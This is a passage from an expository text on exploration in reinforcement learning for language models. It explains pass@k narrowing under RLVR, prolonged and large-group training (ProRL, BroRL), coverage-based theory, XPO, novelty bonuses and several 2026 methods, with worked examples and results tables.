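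This does little harm on a problem that A can solve, but another problem may need B. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found evidence that the loss spreads to other problems. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on maths questions and counted how many questions each solved at least once during training. They then compared this with the number solved when they drew the same number of answers from each model as it was before this training. The models in training found correct answers faster at first, but eventually solved fewer questions in total.

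The trained models also gave fewer distinct answers to questions they had not yet solved. Those questions had provided no reward signal, so Song and colleagues attribute the change to training on the solved ones. Generalisation helps an agent reuse what it has learned, but here it also spread the loss of variety to unsolved questions.

### One attempt or 256

Researchers measure this narrowing with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

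$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the chance to 80% on half of the problems and lowers it to 0.1% on the rest, pass@1 rises to 40% but pass@256 falls to 61%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models before and after RLVR, drawing k answers per problem, with k up to 1,024. The trained models did better at small k, but the original models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 maths problems, sampling eight answers per problem, and tested it on 821 others.

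| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model solved about 43 fewer test problems within 256 attempts than it had before. The drop was small early on and depended on the algorithm. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, three produced models with a slightly higher pass@256 on the test problems than the original model.

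Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in maths, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the original model had answered 25 such problems correctly, and 24 of them had at least one answer with valid reasoning. The researchers also made the trained model's sampling more random, raising the temperature until its output was as varied as the original's, but this recovered only part of the loss in pass@k.

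Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR made solutions the model could already produce more likely, without adding new ones. On the 30 problems of a 2024 maths competition, the original model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original model had also solved.

These results come from particular training runs and don't establish a limit on what training can achieve. Pass@256 is also a poor measure of very rare solutions. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 256 attempts will miss that ability 97% of the time.

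### Longer training and larger groups

One response was to train for longer. ProRL, a 2025 project at NVIDIA, ran RLVR for thousands of steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on this kind of prolonged training, identifies entropy collapse as a central obstacle. The model settles early on a narrow set of outputs, so GRPO has few distinct outputs to compare. Raising the sampling temperature delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

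Two other changes worked better. One allowed unlikely tokens to gain more probability in a single update. The other penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, which the researchers replaced from time to time with a more recent copy. With training data from five areas, including maths, code and logic puzzles, pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points on maths and 54.8 on the puzzles. But pass@1 alone can't show whether the model solved problems that it couldn't solve before.

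ProRL's progress eventually levelled off. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point with 512 answers per problem instead of 16. When a group's rewards are positive overall, a correct token that doesn't appear in the group can lose probability to tokens that do. Larger groups are less likely to miss rare correct tokens. A token with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 but only 0.6% of groups of 512.

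| Continued training | Hours | Maths | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 answers per problem | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 answers per problem | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 answers per problem | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

So the plateau was not a limit of the model, although the gains were only one to two points. The two versions also differed in their learning rates and in the number of problems per step. Liu and colleagues report that 62% of the samples were useful for training when groups were large, compared with 41% when they were small. Part of that difference comes from how samples are counted, because a single correct answer among 512 makes the whole group count as useful.

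### What the base model's coverage costs

How much of this cost could a cleverer algorithm avoid? Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs: drawing answers from a model and checking their rewards. They measure the base model, the model before reinforcement learning, by its coverage coefficient,

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)},$$

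where x is a prompt and y a complete answer. This is the earlier coverage ratio applied to whole answers. The target policy π\* maximises reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model.

With β = 0.1 and rewards of 0 or 1, if the base model solves a problem with probability 0.001, the target policy solves it 96% of the time and C is about 957. If that probability is one in a million, the target policy succeeds only 2.2% of the time, because the penalty keeps it close to the base model, and C is about 21,600. C can never exceed e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 here.

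Foster and colleagues prove that on some tasks every algorithm must either draw a number of samples that grows with C, up to a limit that depends on β, or check a large share of all possible answers. Exploration can't remove the need for these samples, but it can greatly reduce the number of reward checks.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, first draws many answers from the base model and checks only those that differ enough from the ones it has already checked. It then repeatedly fits a reward model to the results, uses the reward model to favour promising answers from the base model, and checks some of those answers. The number of checks is polynomial in the number of features that describe an answer and doesn't grow with C.

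The theory assumes that these features stay fixed, as if training changed only a network's last layer. The lower bound also comes from a worst case with a single prompt and one hidden good answer. The bound doesn't rule out that training on easier problems makes solutions to harder ones more likely.

Working on partial answers can reduce the amount of sampling needed, just as learning the lock one press at a time takes fewer attempts. Under an additional assumption about the form of the best policy, Foster and colleagues replace coverage of whole answers with coverage of single tokens. Their method restarts from partial answers, much as Go-Explore restores saved game states.

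### Optimism for language models

XPO, Xie and colleagues' algorithm, learns from preferences instead of verified answers. A person or another model picks the better of two answers. Online direct preference optimization (Online DPO), a common method, samples pairs from the current model and makes the preferred answers more likely. Xie and colleagues prove that Online DPO can fail even when only two answers are possible. If the base model gives the better answer a tiny probability, Online DPO may not find it for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 when β = 0.01.

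XPO adds a term to the training objective that lowers the probability of answers the base model typically gives. Here, a policy that moves away from those answers implies that better rewards exist elsewhere, so the term works like a high initial value estimate. XPO needs a polynomial number of comparisons, even if the base model has poor coverage. In a preliminary experiment, it matched several variants of DPO with significantly less preference data. However, Foster and colleagues note that nobody knows whether XPO's objective can be optimised in polynomial time.

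Another approach gives a bonus for unusual answers. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, describe each answer by a vector h, the average of the language model's internal activations as it processes the answer. The bonus is

$$b=h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_j h_jh_j^{\top},$$

where the sum covers all answers in the group and λ is a small constant. Suppose nine answers have the vector (1, 0), a tenth has (0, 1), and λ = 1 for simplicity. The common answers get a bonus of 1/10 each and the unusual one gets 1/2.

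The bonus also gives GRPO a signal when every answer is wrong. With the usual standardisation, the unusual answer in this example has an advantage of 3 and the others −1/3. When every answer fails, scaling the bonus down does not change these advantages, so even a tiny bonus can push the model strongly towards an answer that is merely different.

Tuyls and colleagues used the bonus to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, then tested it on competition problems. It needed 80 attempts to match the GRPO-trained model's result with 256. Across three maths benchmarks, plain GRPO did worse than the original model when each was allowed many attempts per problem, while training with the bonus preserved or improved the original model's results.

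They also used the bonus without training, to choose which of many sampled answers to check. This helped strong models most and sometimes harmed weak ones, whose internal activations may be less informative. It did not help at a high sampling temperature, probably because incoherent answers look novel, as the noisy television does to a game-playing agent.

Song and colleagues count final answers instead. Their models could reach each answer through very many reasoning paths, but they gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. The bonus for a final answer is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. The bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve their test results.

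Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages the model to repeat wrong answers too often. One check is enough to show that an answer is wrong, but the answer still earns a bonus of 0.5 after four tries. Subtracting a constant from the bonus, so that it became negative for frequent answers, worked better.

Another version penalised repeated answers within a group. On unsolved questions, it produced 5.4 distinct answers per group of eight, compared with 4.9 for the count bonus with the constant subtracted and 4.8 for GRPO. It solved fewer questions during training than the count bonus, but its final model had higher pass@k at large k. A count bonus can reward a whole group for repeating one rarely seen answer, which is useful for searching but bad for pass@k.

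### Results from 2026

By late 2026, researchers had several ways to counter the narrowing, at least in small open models. Cai and colleagues reported the clearest gain at large k. They first drew 256 answers per problem to find the problems a model rarely or never solved. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the smaller model learned from them before continuing with GRPO. They ran three rounds of this on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

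Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, and pass@1 also rose, while ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. Because the solutions came from a teacher, this is stronger evidence that a few demonstrations can supply missing coverage than that the models explored better on their own. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's answers raised pass@k at every k they tested.

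Other methods use no teacher. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) rewards varied correct answers and restarts from promising partial ones. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six maths benchmarks, it beat GRPO by about 5 points on pass@1 and 7 on pass@16. Jin and colleagues adjust how GRPO divides credit according to how surprising each answer is and how often the model solves the problem. They report better coverage and higher accuracy. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores whole sets of answers for both accuracy and variety, which also raised pass@k.

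*Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) describes a method that alters the model's internal activations while it samples training answers. Average accuracy was 4.87 points higher than with GRPO for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only 1.87 points higher for one with 8 billion. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) instead inserts learned steering words at sentence boundaries where the model is uncertain how to continue.

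Most of these experiments concern single answers to problems with a checkable solution. Tasks in which the model acts, observes the result and acts again are closer to the games and locks discussed earlier. *Failing to Explore* (January 2026) tested language models, including GPT-5 models, on such tasks. They settled too early on poor solutions, gained little from extra attempts and did worse than simple explore-and-exploit methods, though newer models may do better. Splitting the same number of attempts among several independent runs consistently helped, as did periodically summarising the history.
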